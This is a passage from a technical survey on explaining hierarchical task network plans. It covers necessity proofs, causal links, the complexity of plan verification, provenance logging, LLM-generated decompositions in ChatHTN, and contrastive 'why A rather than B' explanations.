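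| 8 | Nec(enterAlbum) | axiom 2, lines 6 and 7 |

The user has to enter the album because the phone must be in album mode before they can select a picture. They must select a picture before pressing "send by e-mail". Pressing that button is part of sending the picture, which is what the user asked for.

Each inference takes an axiom of the form "if A then B" and an already established A, and concludes B. Bercher and colleagues point out that all the axioms are Horn clauses, a restricted kind of if-then rule, and that this makes it possible to decide whether a proof exists. No procedure can always decide this for first-order logic in general.

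Seegebarth and colleagues describe the explanations as provably correct with respect to the planner. Like Nonlin's entries, they still depend on the domain description. If the description wrongly stated that selecting a picture requires album mode, the proof would still be valid.

### Choosing the level of detail

A finished plan has causal links only between primitive steps. An abstract step that the planner inserted to supply a condition would therefore have no explanation, because no method introduced it and no link mentions it. Explanations by decomposition alone would also be very short, since most hierarchies are only a few layers deep. Two further axioms deal with this by letting an abstract step inherit the causal relations of its parts:

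- If s supplies p to a part of s′, then s supplies p to s′.
- If a part of s supplies p to s′, then s supplies p to s′.

In the phone plan, `selectPic` supplies PicSelected to `pressSendByEMail`. `selectPic` is part of `displayPic` and `pressSendByEMail` is part of `sendPic`, so applying each axiom once gives CR(displayPic, PicSelected, sendPic). This allows another proof that entering the album is necessary. `sendPic` is necessary by axiom 3, `displayPic` by axiom 2 and `enterAlbum` by axiom 4. The answer no longer includes the e-mail button. The reason for entering the album is now that it is part of displaying a picture, which has to happen before the user can send it.

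The two axioms allow slightly too many relations. According to the paper, having a recipient is not a precondition of `sendPic`, because one of the task's own steps establishes it. As printed, however, the axioms yield CR(chooseRecipient, RecipientSet, sendPic), and even a relation in which `sendPic` supplies the recipient to itself. Neither relation makes an unnecessary step look necessary, but a program that put them into words could produce some odd sentences.

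Facts, like steps, can be too detailed. The goals of the phone plan are that the picture is attached and the e-mail sent, so a program could say that the user should send the picture so that it is attached to an e-mail. This is correct but leaves out the purpose of sending it. Hybrid planning domains can define abstract facts, and here PicTransferred is true if the picture is attached and the e-mail sent, if it is printed and the fax sent, or if it is attached and the multimedia message sent. Further axioms join the two goals and replace them with PicTransferred. The program can then explain that the user should send the picture so that somebody receives it, a reason Seegebarth and colleagues call "plausible, albeit trivial".

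The 2012 program produced only proofs. Bercher and colleagues describe how a later assistant for connecting a home theatre turns them into text. It has one sentence pattern for axiom 2 ("This provides that …, needed to …") and another for axiom 4 ("Do this to …"), and it leaves lifting out of the text. One proof that applies six axioms becomes three sentences. According to these, the user should plug the audio end of a cable into the receiver to connect the Blu-ray player to it. That gives the receiver an audio signal, which it needs before the user connects it to the television. The television then has an audio signal, which is the goal.

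### Explaining the order of steps

A user may also ask why one step comes before another. If both steps are primitive and the earlier one supplies something to the later one, the answer is simple. Explaining the order of abstract steps is harder because they take time and can overlap.

Suppose that the user enters the album, finds no suitable picture, switches to the camera, takes a new picture and selects it. `takePicture` supplies a picture to the abstract task `displayPicture`, so it might seem that taking the picture must come first. But entering the album is already part of displaying a picture, so `displayPicture` had started before the user switched to the camera. All that follows is that the user takes the picture before `displayPicture` ends. The axioms therefore give each step s a start and an end, which coincide if it is primitive, and draw different conclusions from CR(s, p, s′)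 in each case:

| Supplier s | User s′ | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| primitive | primitive | s ends before s′ starts |
| primitive | abstract | s ends before s′ ends |
| abstract | primitive | s starts before s′ starts |
| abstract | abstract | s starts before s′ ends |

To show that something comes before an abstract task, the program has to show that it comes before every part of that task.

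Some orderings serve only to keep one step from undoing what another needs, and neither Nonlin's goal structure nor I-X's annotations recorded them. Seegebarth and colleagues add a fact for each such ordering. Dem(s″, s) records that the planner put the interfering step s″ before s, the step that supplies the condition, and Pro(s″, s′) records that it put s″ after s′, the step that needs the condition. In the scaffolding example, step 6 uses the scaffolding and step 9 dismantles it, so if the planner puts step 9 after step 6, the record is Pro(9, 6). This record includes neither the scaffolding nor step 4, so a full answer also needs the causal link from step 4 to step 6.

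Bercher and colleagues mention two other sources of order. A method may prescribe an order, which is then as necessary as the task the method carries out. An order may also come only from how the plan is presented. Their assistant shows a partially ordered plan one step at a time, so it has to pick a sequence, and it can try to keep together steps that involve the same device, share a causal link or belong to the same task. If a user questions this kind of order, the system can explain that it was chosen for readability and offer to change it.

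An ordering may be unnecessary even if there is a reason for it. In the rover domain, the simpler of Togarepi and colleagues' two algorithms cut the average number of orderings from 39 to 32, and it could report a reason for each one it kept. Their other algorithm cut the average to 28.5. It also keeps the orderings that the methods impose, but otherwise requires only that each condition have one supplier whose effect nothing undoes.

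### Thousands of correct answers

Seegebarth and colleagues tested their program on one plan from a phone-assistance domain with over 130 task schemas. The plan had 26 primitive steps, and the planner had decomposed 21 abstract steps to produce it. For each of these 47 steps, the program had two seconds on an ordinary desktop computer to find as many explanations as it could.

The search found between 1 and 8,147 explanations per step, with a mean of 961. It finished in time for 37 steps, so those counts are complete. The other ten steps, including the one with 8,147, might have more. The mean is rather misleading, because half the steps had 58 explanations or fewer and six had only one. Steps near the start of a plan tend to have the most explanations. Many steps supply several facts, so the number of routes to the goal can grow exponentially with distance from it.

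Finding one explanation is easy, because the planner added almost every step either by decomposition or to supply a condition, and any chain of these reasons eventually reaches the goal or the initial plan. Choosing which of several thousand explanations to show is harder, and the paper leaves this open. It suggests factors such as the explanation's length, how well the user knows the tasks it mentions, and how important those tasks are. A program could also leave out steps in the explanation that the user can fill in, but the shortened explanation would no longer be a proof.

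There is some evidence that the level of detail makes a difference to people, though it comes from instructions and not from explanations. Köhn, Wichlacz and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction*, had people build a bridge or a house in the computer game Minecraft, with an HTN planner deciding what to tell them. For each part of the structure, the planner had three methods. It could describe the part block by block, or name it in a single instruction if the player was assumed to know what it was. It could also describe the part block by block while announcing that this was how to build, say, a railing, and use the name from then on. Between 20 and 25 people played each version. These were the average times for the bridge's two oddly shaped railings:

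| | Block by block | Named at once | Taught, then named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First railing | 49 seconds | 130 seconds | 44 seconds |
| Second railing | 38 seconds | 13 seconds | 18 seconds |

Players who had to guess what a railing looked like lost a lot of time on the first one but none on the second. They rated their instructions 2.4 out of 5, compared with 2.3 for block-by-block instructions and 3.4 for teaching. If explanations work the same way, the best level of detail depends on what the reader knows at that moment, so detail that helps at step 3 may be tedious by step 30.

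Choosing the right level doesn't help much if the instruction is badly worded. In the house example, naming the walls at once got them built fastest, as Köhn and colleagues had predicted, but the roof went badly. They attribute the trouble with the roof to wording, since the instruction for a row of blocks was correct but very hard to follow.

In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 participants why plans had become worse, or impossible, after a constraint was added. Participants used a different kind of abstraction in their explanations. They picked out a detail of the problem, such as a weight limit on a bridge, whose removal would make the difference in plan quality disappear. This helps show what people regard as a cause, but it doesn't settle how far up the task tree an answer should go.

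### What "necessary" means here

Seegebarth and colleagues call a step necessary if removing it from the plan would make that plan impossible to execute. But their axioms can also count a step as necessary when the plan could be executed without it. Suppose the method for sending a picture also had the user preview the message, and no later step depended on the preview. Under Axiom 4, the preview would be necessary. The phone would still send the picture without it, but the plan would no longer follow the method.

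The causal axioms have a similar gap. Sreedharan, Muise and Kambhampati (2023), in *Generalizing Action Justification and Causal Links to Policies*, note that even a redundant action can have a causal link if another action could supply the same fact or if the fact is already true. For example, if the phone is already showing the album and the planner adds `enterAlbum` anyway, the eight-line proof is still valid without any changes.

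Under a stricter test, an action is "well-justified" only if the plan fails without it. For a fixed sequence, this is easy to check by deleting the action and seeing whether the rest still reaches the goal. For a partially ordered plan, the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Redundant actions occur in practice. Sreedharan and colleagues applied a version of the test to policies, which specify an action for every situation that may arise. In one of their five benchmark domains, about a quarter of the choices failed the test, although some may still have been useful in particular circumstances.

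The proof shows what the plan uses a step for. If the recorded supplier is the only one, the proof also shows that the step can't be dropped. Bercher and colleagues claim less than the 2012 paper, saying only that the explanation gives an action's purpose within the presented plan.

The proof doesn't show that every plan needs the step. A plan that sent the picture as a multimedia message wouldn't need the e-mail button, and one that took a new photograph might never open the album. Planning researchers call an action a landmark if every solution must contain it, and determining whether an action is a landmark is generally as hard as planning itself. The proof also doesn't show that this plan is the best, because the axioms don't include costs or any method the planner didn't use.

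### Correct but absurd

Lindner and Olz (2022), in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links*, raise a different objection, which is that explanations based on causal links can be silly even when every link is right. In their main example, a robot has to serve a coke from a fridge that holds only one, and also make sure the fridge has coke in it. It serves the coke and then refills the fridge. Refilling requires an empty space, which serving the coke creates, so a program that treats each link as a purpose will say that the robot served the coke in order to refill the fridge.

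Under the 2012 axioms, this is a valid proof. Refilling is necessary because it supplies a goal, and serving is necessary because it supplies something to refilling. There is also a sensible proof, in which serving the coke is itself a goal, and a program could select it by preferring explanations that reach a goal directly. Lindner and Olz show that this won't always work. If the customer pays after being served, and the robot's goal is to get paid, then both explanations reach the goal only through a later action, so the preference favors neither.

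They describe three other problems:

- A robot passes too close to someone and then says sorry. It could have said sorry anyway, so the apology has no precondition, and no causal link connects it to the passing.
- A robot serves coffee and water to someone who wanted a drink. Both actions achieve that goal, and the links don't show which one was meant to.
- A program shortens an explanation by skipping the middle of a chain. In the coke example, this gives "serving coke achieves there being coke in the fridge".

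The last problem affects Seegebarth and colleagues less than Lindner and Olz suggest. Seegebarth and colleagues' axioms pass necessity along a chain of steps, but they don't imply that the first step supplies what the last step supplies. The problem arises only when a program omits steps to shorten the text. The apology example is also only partly a problem for the axioms. They can prove that the apology is necessary, because it achieves the goal that no offence remains, and a Dem fact could explain why the robot passes the person before it apologises. But the axioms can't express that the robot apologises because it came too close.

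Lindner and Olz separate facts that make an action possible, which they call enablers, from facts that make it necessary, which they call demanders. To test whether a fact is a demander, they suppose that it had been false just before the action. If the plan could then have reached the goal without that action, and perhaps without some of the later ones, the fact is a demander. For example, if there had still been coke in the fridge after the robot served one, the robot wouldn't have had to refill the fridge, so the empty fridge is a demander. Similarly, if the robot hadn't offended anyone, it wouldn't have had to apologise, so the offence is a demander even though it is not a precondition of the apology.

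A precondition that is not a demander is a proper enabler. The program uses different words for the two, so the robot now says that serving the coke leaves the fridge empty, which "requires" refilling it. The wording also depends on the goal. The chair's being in the office "enables" the robot to move it if the goal is to bring the chair into the hallway, but "requires" the move if the goal is to get the chair out of the office.

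Lindner and Olz demonstrated this on a robot that asked someone to open a laboratory door, went through, and asked for the door to be closed to keep the noise in. Computing the links and the text for this three-step plan took 120 milliseconds. Longer plans will be harder, because deciding whether a fact is a demander is NP-complete, whereas ordinary causal links are quick to compute. The method doesn't solve the problem of the two drinks or determine when it is safe to skip steps. Lindner and Olz also rely on their own sense of which explanations sound right, and didn't test the explanations on users.

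Their definition would need to change before it could handle HTN plans. It depends on whether a shorter plan would still reach the goal, but many HTN problems have tasks and no goal. In that case doing nothing reaches the goal, and every fact becomes a demander of every action. The definition would have to depend instead on whether the shorter plan still carries out the task.

### Later systems

In *Provenance-Based Assessment of Plans in Context*, Friedman, Goldman and colleagues (2020) extended SHOP3, a widely used HTN planner, to record the causal links, methods and sources of information behind a plan while generating it. In their example, the plan has both an aircraft and a ground rover try to send back an image of a target, but the rover's route depends on a terrain map that the user considers unreliable.

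For each action or belief m, the program computes E(m), a list of alternative sets of assumptions, any one of which is enough to support m. To find out whether the plan can do without some items N, it removes every set that contains any of them:

E(m)/N = {S ∈ E(m) : N ∩ S = ∅}

If nothing is left, m can't survive the loss of everything in N. If the user rejects the terrain map, the aircraft's set remains, so the goal still has support. This comes closer than Nec(s) to what an auditor usually wants to know, because it accounts for other suppliers in the same plan. The program also estimates confidence, rating a step that needs several inputs as reliable as the worst of them and a goal with several independent routes as reliable as the best. If confidence is 0.2 in the terrain map and 0.8 in an elevation map, the user can see at once which half of the plan to worry about. Friedman and colleagues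 demonstrate the program on examples but don't report a study with users.

Researchers still use decomposition trees as evidence. Roman Barták, in a talk summarised in the HPlan Workshop's *HPlanProceedings 2025* (2025), described validators that take a bare list of actions and, if the list is valid, return its decomposition as proof. The proof concerns the plan as a whole, not the purpose of any one step. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) generates explanations from goal-plan trees, which are similar to decomposition trees and are used for agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions. Goal-plan trees include the options an agent could have taken as well as those it took.

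Many systems still lack a convenient way to query their records. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) assesses a service robot that fetches things like hot coffee with sugar, using the planner CHIMP, which decomposes tasks as an HTN planner does. The robot logs what it did and why. Developers can reliably answer a broad range of questions from the log because it comes directly from the planner, but they have to find the answers by hand.

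## Can the reasons be recovered if the planner did not keep them?

Every explanation in the previous section depends on something the planner stored. Many planners store little, and a plan may reach the person checking it long after the planner has stopped running. A program can usually recover the causal links easily from the finished plan. Recovering the decompositions can take a very long time, and more than one set of them may fit the plan. The planner's reasons for preferring one option to another usually cannot be recovered.

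### Rebuilding the causal links

For a plain sequence of actions, the program takes each precondition of each step and searches backwards for the nearest earlier step that makes it true. If no step does, the fact comes from the initial situation. Partially ordered plans take more work, because the program has to allow for every sequence that the orderings permit. *A validation-structure-based theory of plan modification and reuse* (Kambhampati and Hendler, 1992) points out that the time still grows only polynomially with the size of the plan if the actions are simple enough.

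The rebuilt links may differ from the planner's own. If two crews put up scaffolding before step 6, the backward search picks the later crew, but the planner may have relied on the earlier one and added the later crew for a different job. Both links correctly describe how the plan could work, even though the planner used only one of them.

Kambhampati and Hendler used these links to adapt old plans to new problems. Their program, PRIAR, used a modified version of Nonlin as its planner. They call each link a validation and write it as a 4-tuple:

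⟨E, nₛ, C, n_d⟩

Here the effect E of the source step nₛ satisfies the condition C of the destination step n_d. The scaffolding link becomes ⟨scaffolding erected, 4, scaffolding erected, 6⟩. E and C are listed separately because an effect can satisfy a condition that follows from it but is not identical to it.

PRIAR then attaches the validations to the decomposition tree, so that each task has a summary of how it connects to the rest of the plan. Kambhampati and Hendler demonstrate this on a problem with blocks A, B and C on a table, where the goal is A on B and B on C. These are some of the entries for the task of getting A onto B:

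| List | Which validations it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e-conditions | source inside the task, destination outside | A is on B, for the final goal |
| e-preconditions | source outside, destination inside | the tops of A and B are clear, from the initial situation |
| p-conditions | both ends outside, but the fact has to stay true during the task | B is on C, for the final goal |

PRIAR fills in the lists for the lowest level of the tree and works upwards. A parent copies a validation from its child's list unless the other end of that validation also lies inside the parent. In the house plan from earlier sections, both the finished flooring and the air conditioning depend on "pour basement floor". The list for "decorate" leaves out the link to the flooring, since "decorate" contains both ends of it, but includes the link to the air conditioning, which belongs to "install services".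 A client who wants to cancel the decorating could see from that one list that the air conditioning depends on it. For a plan with N steps at the lowest level, the time for the whole computation grows with N².

When the problem changes, PRIAR checks for unnecessary, missing and failing validations. In the three-block problem, if A on B is no longer a goal, the validation for that goal is unnecessary. If the goal is now to have A on a new block D, a validation is missing. If D is on A at the start, the validation for A's clear top fails. PRIAR adds tasks to supply what is missing and removes any part of the tree that has no e-conditions left. Removing one part can leave the steps that supplied it without a purpose, so PRIAR checks those too. In the blocks domain, this reduced planning effort by a factor of up to 10 to 100 compared with starting again.

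A step that survives this pruning has a justification, though not always a good one. Kambhampati and Hendler imagine a plan in which someone takes a flight and buys a newspaper at the airport. If the flight is no longer needed, PRIAR still keeps the trip to the airport, because that is where the person buys the newspaper. Kambhampati and Hendler suggest weighing the importance of the lost purposes against that of the remaining ones, but PRIAR doesn't do this.

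PRIAR could compute all three lists after planning, but during planning it still had to record the method that decomposed each task and the orderings that the decomposition added.

### Rebuilding the decompositions

A program can check a non-hierarchical plan by stepping through its actions to see whether each can be executed and whether the goal holds at the end. An HTN plan must also come from the initial task by decomposition. HTN plan verification is the problem of deciding, from the actions alone, whether any choice of methods could have produced them. A program that verifies a plan by finding such a choice has also rebuilt a decomposition tree.

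*On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proved that this problem is NP-complete, so it is hard in general. A proposed tree is easy to check, though, if it shows which action in the plan each leaf stands for. The problem remains NP-complete even if the actions have no preconditions or effects, the methods impose no order, no task can contain another copy of itself, and the tree is only two levels deep.

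The proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts from vertex cover, a known hard problem, which asks whether a given number of points in a network is enough to touch every line. In the paper's example, the network has five points and six lines, and the question is whether three points are enough. Behnke and colleagues turn this into a plan of 30 actions, with six identical actions for each point. The initial task has three kinds of subtask:

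- six tasks, one for each line, which can become an action for the point at either end
- two tasks that each use up all six actions of a single point, which keeps that point out of the cover
- twelve filler tasks, each of which can become any one action

These can produce exactly the 30 actions only if three points cover all the lines. The actions can be executed in any order, so the only difficulty is working out which task each action came from. Similarly, *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2024) shows that verification stays NP-hard when every task is already primitive and the tasks form separate chains. Nothing is left to decompose, but the verifier still has to match the actions to the chains.

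Verification is much easier if every method puts its subtasks in a fixed sequence. It then resembles parsing a sentence with a grammar, and the time grows with the cube of the plan's length, according to Höller, Wichlacz and colleagues (2021) in *Compiling HTN Plan Verification Problems into HTN Planning Problems*. Verification is also easy if the planner supplies its decompositions and labels every task, so that a program can distinguish two occurrences of the same action. Behnke and colleagues show that without the labels, matching the plan to the result of the decompositions is itself NP-complete.

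These results assume that the domain description lists every method separately for each combination of objects. People normally write methods with variables, such as one flight method for all aircraft and places. In *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025) found that verification with such descriptions is PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask and EXPTIME-complete if methods can be empty. They also found that a fixed order of subtasks no longer makes verification easier. Both classes contain NP and probably much harder problems. Listing every combination first doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the list can be enormous.

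Höller and colleagues use an ordinary HTN planner to check the plan. They change the domain so that it allows only the sequence of actions being checked. Suppose the plan is to fly to a village, drop medicine and photograph the floods. In the changed domain, each action raises a counter by 1. The flight requires the counter to be at 0, the drop requires it to be at 1, and the photograph requires it to be at 2. No other action is possible, and the goal is to get the counter to 3. If the planner can solve this problem from the original tasks, the plan is valid, and the methods the planner used give a tree.

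### Two trees for one plan

The tree that a verifier finds may not be the one behind the plan. In the flood example, suppose that the initial tasks are to deliver the medicine and to survey the floods, in either order. Each task has two methods, one that includes the flight and one for when an aircraft is already at the village. Two trees then produce the same three actions:

| Action | Parent task in tree 1 | Parent task in tree 2 |
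|---|---|---|
| fly to the village | deliver the medicine | survey the floods |
| drop the medicine | deliver the medicine | deliver the medicine |
| photograph the floods | survey the floods | survey the floods |

The causal links are the same in both trees, because the drop and the photograph both need the aircraft at the village. A verifier would accept either tree and could stop at the first one it found. But suppose a coordinator has authorised the delivery and not the survey. The flight is then approved only in tree 1, and an auditor who has only the actions can't tell which tree the planner used.

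The International Planning Competition avoids the computationally demanding search by requiring planners to output their decompositions. Behnke, Höller and Bercher (2021) explain in *Proceedings of 10th International Planning Competition* that the organisers of the first HTN track had to provide the verifier themselves. In 2023 the organisers verified every plan. According to the *Proceedings of the Hierarchical Task Network (HTN) Track*, if a planner produced an invalid plan, all its problems in that domain counted as unsolved, and if it produced invalid plans in more than one domain, it was disqualified.

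The decomposition tree submitted with a plan can fit the plan without showing how the planner found it. Many planners rewrite the methods before they start searching, so they have to translate their decompositions back into the original methods. Höller and colleagues note that a planner sometimes has no decompositions to translate, for instance if another program has shortened the plan afterwards. *The TOAD System for Totally Ordered HTN Planning in the 2023 IPC* (Höller, 2023) describes a planner that loosens the hierarchy so that more plans count as solutions, uses a non-hierarchical planner to find one, and then verifies that plan against the original methods. Any tree for the original methods has to come from the verification, when the actions are already fixed.

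### Justification and actual cause

TOAD's verified plans are as sound as any others, and a decomposition tree found afterwards is a proper justification for them, but it isn't the reason the actions are in the plan. In an audit, the justification and the reason can support different conclusions.

A justification is a claim about the finished plan, such as that a step supplies a condition or belongs to a method. Anyone who has the plan and the domain description can check it, no matter who worked it out or when. The actual cause of a step is something that happened while the planner was running. In Polyak's blocks example, the planner put C on the table because the table came first in a list, although a good justification for the step was that B was about to move.

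An auditor deciding whether to carry out a particular plan mostly needs justifications. Someone who wants to know whether to rely on the planner again, or which faulty rule produced a bad step, needs the cause. Running the planner again can reveal the cause if the program makes the same choices every time and the auditor still has the same version, methods and input. Otherwise the cause has to come from a log.

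People's explanations have the same weakness. Friedman and colleagues note that a person's explanation can differ from how they actually reached the decision, and that people learn from their training and culture to give rationalisations.

### What SHOP3 logs as it plans

Some of the reasons behind a plan are in neither the plan nor the domain description, so no later computation can recover them. If a rover's route depends on a road being passable, a program can trace the route back to that fact in the initial situation, but it can't determine whether the fact came from a recent survey or an old map.

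Friedman and colleagues' extension of SHOP3 keeps this information by recording causal links, methods and sources during planning. The software that prepares the planning problem can attach a source to each initial fact, and SHOP3 carries that source along the causal links. When a precondition holds only by inference from other facts, SHOP3 traces the inference back to the actions and sources behind it.

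The system then converts the record to PROV, a standard format for describing where information came from. Planned tasks become activities, beliefs and information sources become entities, and the people or machines that carry out the tasks become agents. A user can select any of these and see what it depends on and what depends on it. Friedman and colleagues list the questions that the system can and can't answer:

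| Question | Answered? |
|---|---|
| How reliable is the information behind this course of action? | yes |
| Which sources, sensors or agents does this action depend on? | yes |
| How much of the plan has this source influenced? | yes |
| Can the plan do without this source or agent? | yes |
| What assumptions does this belief or action need? | yes |
| Why did you do that? | yes |
| Why is that safer or cheaper than something else? | partly |
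| Why do I need to change the plan now? | partly |
| Why can't you do that? | no |
| Why didn't you do something else? | no |

The question about assumptions covers things that people rarely write into a plan. Using a GPS sensor to find a rover's position, for example, assumes that the sensor is on the rover. If someone has entered that assumption, the system can find every later belief and action that depends on it, but it can't discover an assumption that nobody entered.

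The system can't answer the last two questions because its record comes from the finished tree, which contains nothing about actions the planner didn't select. The record therefore gives only part of the actual cause of a step. It shows which method the planner used and what information it relied on, but not why it preferred that method. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a planner that also represented its decision points could explain some of its choices.

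They didn't track who wrote each method or inference rule, but they expected this to be easy to add because developers usually keep domain descriptions in version control, which records who changed what. They also mention tracing a method back into a machine learning system, which has since become more relevant.

### Decompositions from a language model

Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, describe a planner that asks ChatGPT for a decomposition when none of its own methods works. An abstract task in ChatHTN has preconditions and effects, so the program can state what the task should achieve. It queries the model in two steps:

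1. It sends the task, the current state and the available actions, and asks for a logical breakdown into subtasks.
2. It sends the answer back and asks the model to restate it as a bare list of the available actions, without explanations.

ChatHTN adds the listed actions to its plan, followed by a verifier task. The verifier is an action that changes nothing and has the abstract task's effects as its preconditions. If the model's actions haven't achieved those effects, the verifier can't be executed, and the planner rejects the decomposition. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues were surprised to find that they needed verifiers after hand-written methods too, because methods that were correct on their own could go wrong when combined with ChatGPT's decompositions.

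The verifiers guarantee that a finished plan achieves its tasks, so an auditor can justify each decomposition from the model on the grounds that its actions together bring about the required effects. This justification is sound but limited, because the verifiers don't check whether every action was needed. If the model sent an aircraft through a third airport for no reason, the package would still arrive and the plan would pass verification.

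ChatHTN keeps little record of why ChatGPT chose its actions. Any reasons ChatGPT gave would be in its first answer, but the published algorithm returns only the list of actions. A developer could save that answer, though nothing in ChatHTN checks whether the reasons in it are true. Running the query again is no substitute for saving the answer. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues report that ChatGPT rarely gave the same output twice, even at the setting that should make it least random. They used GPT-4-turbo, which newer models have surpassed, but the algorithm would still not return a better model's reasons.

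The tree is also less informative where the model has filled it in. ChatGPT has to answer in primitive actions, so these become direct children of the task. If the missing method is near the top of the hierarchy, the model may have to plan the whole problem, and dozens of actions could share the same parent and explanation. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues plan to let the model propose abstract tasks as well.

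A later version of ChatHTN stores successful answers as new methods, which saves a query of several seconds each time. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* explains how the program uses goal regression to work out when such a method applies. Goal regression starts from the required effects and goes back through the actions. If g is the set of facts needed after an action, the set needed before it is (g \ add) ∪ pre, where add is what the action makes true and pre is its preconditions.

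In the paper's example, a drone rescues Maria from a place called Zulu and takes her to a safe haven. With the preconditions one would expect these actions to have, the calculation runs as follows, from the last action to the first:

| Action | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|
| drop Maria at the haven | Maria is on board, the drone is at the haven |
| fly from Zulu to the haven | Maria is on board, the drone is at Zulu |
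| pick up Maria at Zulu | Maria is at Zulu, the drone is at Zulu |
| fly from the haven to Zulu | Maria is at Zulu, the drone is at the haven |

The last row gives the method's preconditions. The program replaces Maria, Zulu and the other names with variables, and can then use the method to rescue John without asking ChatGPT again.

These preconditions fully justify the steps, since they show when the steps will work and why each is there. But the program computed them after the model had answered, so they don't show why the model proposed this route or whether it considered another. The stored method has a task, preconditions and subtasks, like one written by an expert, and has no place to record that it came from a language model. Someone who traced a step in a later plan back to this method would need a separate log to find that out.

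## How does a planner answer "why this rather than that?"

A program can work out what would have happened if a planner had chosen a different option, even if nobody recorded the reason for the original choice. It adds the alternative the user asked about to the planning problem as a constraint, plans again, and compares the two plans. The result is a contrastive explanation, an answer to "why A rather than B?"

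### The alternative behind the question

*Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) sets out a research programme for this kind of answer. It lists six questions that a planner should be able to handle, starting with "Why did you do that?" In a long plan, the person asking may not see which later step needs the action, in which case a causal link is a good answer. In a short plan, people can usually see this for themselves, and Fox and colleagues think the question is then far more likely to mean "Why did you do A? I would have done B."

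"Explainable Planning" (Fox et al., 2017) treats a request for an explanation as an attempt to uncover something that the person believes the system knows and they don't. If someone asks why the planner chose action A rather than B, it doesn't help to tell them that A brought the planner closer to the goal or had the best score in its search, even if that is true. A useful answer shows that a plan with B has a flaw, or at least that the plan with A is no worse.

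A record of what the planner did rarely contains enough to explain why it chose one option over another. For example, a decomposition tree that includes a rescue by helicopter doesn't show how long the rescue would have taken by road. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that even a record of the planner's decision points wouldn't support full "what if" questions. A log of options, such as Nonlin-DR's, helps only if the planner explored the rejected option far enough to determine its consequences.

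Fox and colleagues therefore propose to explore the alternative when somebody asks about it. The program runs the plan up to the point where the person would do B, applies B, and plans from the resulting state. The planner might undo B and continue as before, which would explain nothing, so they suggest forbidding it to return to the state it was in before B. It may still rejoin the original plan some steps later, and the program can then compare the costs of the two routes. Otherwise it finds a different way to finish or no plan at all.

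### What people ask about plans

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, collected questions from 15 people with no background in planning. Each participant watched animations of three plans, in which a family crossed a river, trucks and aircraft delivered six packages, and a robot arranged objects on a grid. They wrote down every question they had, 168 in total. Of these, 157 began with "why", 6 with "what" and 5 with "how".

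The researchers sorted 151 of the questions into seven types. Each type implies a constraint on the alternative plan:

| Question | Times asked | What the alternative plan has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Why is action A in the plan? | 75 | leave A out |
| Why does the plan use A at this point, rather than B? | 35 | use B at this point |
| Why is A not in the plan? | 17 | include A |
| Why does A come before B, rather than after it (or the reverse)? | 10 | swap the order |
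| Why is A outside a certain period? | 6 | allow A only within that period |
| Why does A happen at this time, rather than earlier or later? | 6 | move A by at least the stated amount |
| Why is A not used during a certain period? | 2 | include A in that period |

The other 17 were the "what" and "how" questions and six "why" questions about matters such as the animation itself.

The instructions explain part of this result. For the second and third plans, the researchers asked only for questions about decisions or actions in the plan. They set no such limit for the first plan, but 65 of the 67 questions about it still began with "why".

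It is less certain that people had an alternative in mind. One participant gave a clear one, asking why the son had swapped places with the fisherman and adding that the fisherman should have picked up the daughter. In the largest group, the alternative is only that the plan might not have included the action, and the researchers often had to supply that alternative themselves. Some of those participants may just have wanted to know what the action was for, which a causal link or one of Seegebarth and colleagues' proofs could show.

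The seven types also predate the study. *Model-Based Contrastive Explanations for Explainable Planning*, by Krarup, Cashmore and colleagues, listed them after working through the ways a plan could have been different. The study therefore supports the claim that the list covers most of what people ask more strongly than the claim that these are the natural categories.

### From a question to a second plan

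Let Π be the planning model, meaning the actions, the initial state, the goal and the measure of cost, and let φ be the constraint that a question implies. Krarup and colleagues write Π × φ for a restricted model whose every plan is also a plan for Π and satisfies φ. Their program works as follows:

1. The user chooses one of the seven types of question and fills in the actions or times.
2. The program turns the question into φ and builds Π × φ.
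3. The original planner solves the restricted model.
4. A separate validator checks the new plan against the original model.
5. The program shows the two plans side by side with their costs, and highlights the actions that it added, removed or moved.
6. The user accepts a plan or asks another question, which can add a constraint to either model.

The program compiles φ into the model by expressing the constraint with ordinary facts and actions. To exclude action A, it adds a fact, "A not done", that is true at the start and required by the goal. Doing A makes this fact false, so no valid plan can contain A. To require A, the program gives A an extra effect, "A done", and adds that to the goal. To replace A with B at a particular point, it simulates the plan up to that point, applies B, and uses the result as the new initial state. The restricted model is in the same language as the original,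 so the planner needs no changes.

In Krarup and colleagues' main example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to put two pallets on the right shelves. Tom prepares both shelves while Jerry moves the pallets. Tom then drives from shelf 1 to shelf 2 for no obvious reason, and a user asks why. The original plan takes 20.003 time units, and the best plan the planner finds without that move takes 23.502. In the slower plan, Tom stays in front of shelf 1, so Jerry can't reach that shelf and Tom has to fetch the second pallet itself.

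The domain description requires a location to be free before a robot drives there, so a causal link would have shown directly why Tom moved. The comparison shows that the move saves about 3.5 time units, but the user has to work out from the two lists of actions that Tom was in the way. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their program doesn't use the plans' causal structure in its explanations.

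Sometimes the alternative would make the plan impossible to complete. When Tom prepares shelf 6, the second pallet is already there, so the user might ask why Tom doesn't load it instead. If Tom loaded it, both robots would be holding pallets and no shelf would be ready. A robot can't prepare a shelf while it holds a pallet, so neither could ever put its pallet down.

A planner can also satisfy a constraint without doing what the user meant. If someone asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds that action to the plan, where it serves no purpose, for a total of 23.004. Krarup and colleagues built a stricter version that requires the suggested action to contribute to a goal. The planner then had Tom put a pallet on shelf 4 and pick it up again on the way to its destination, which brought the total to 29.003.

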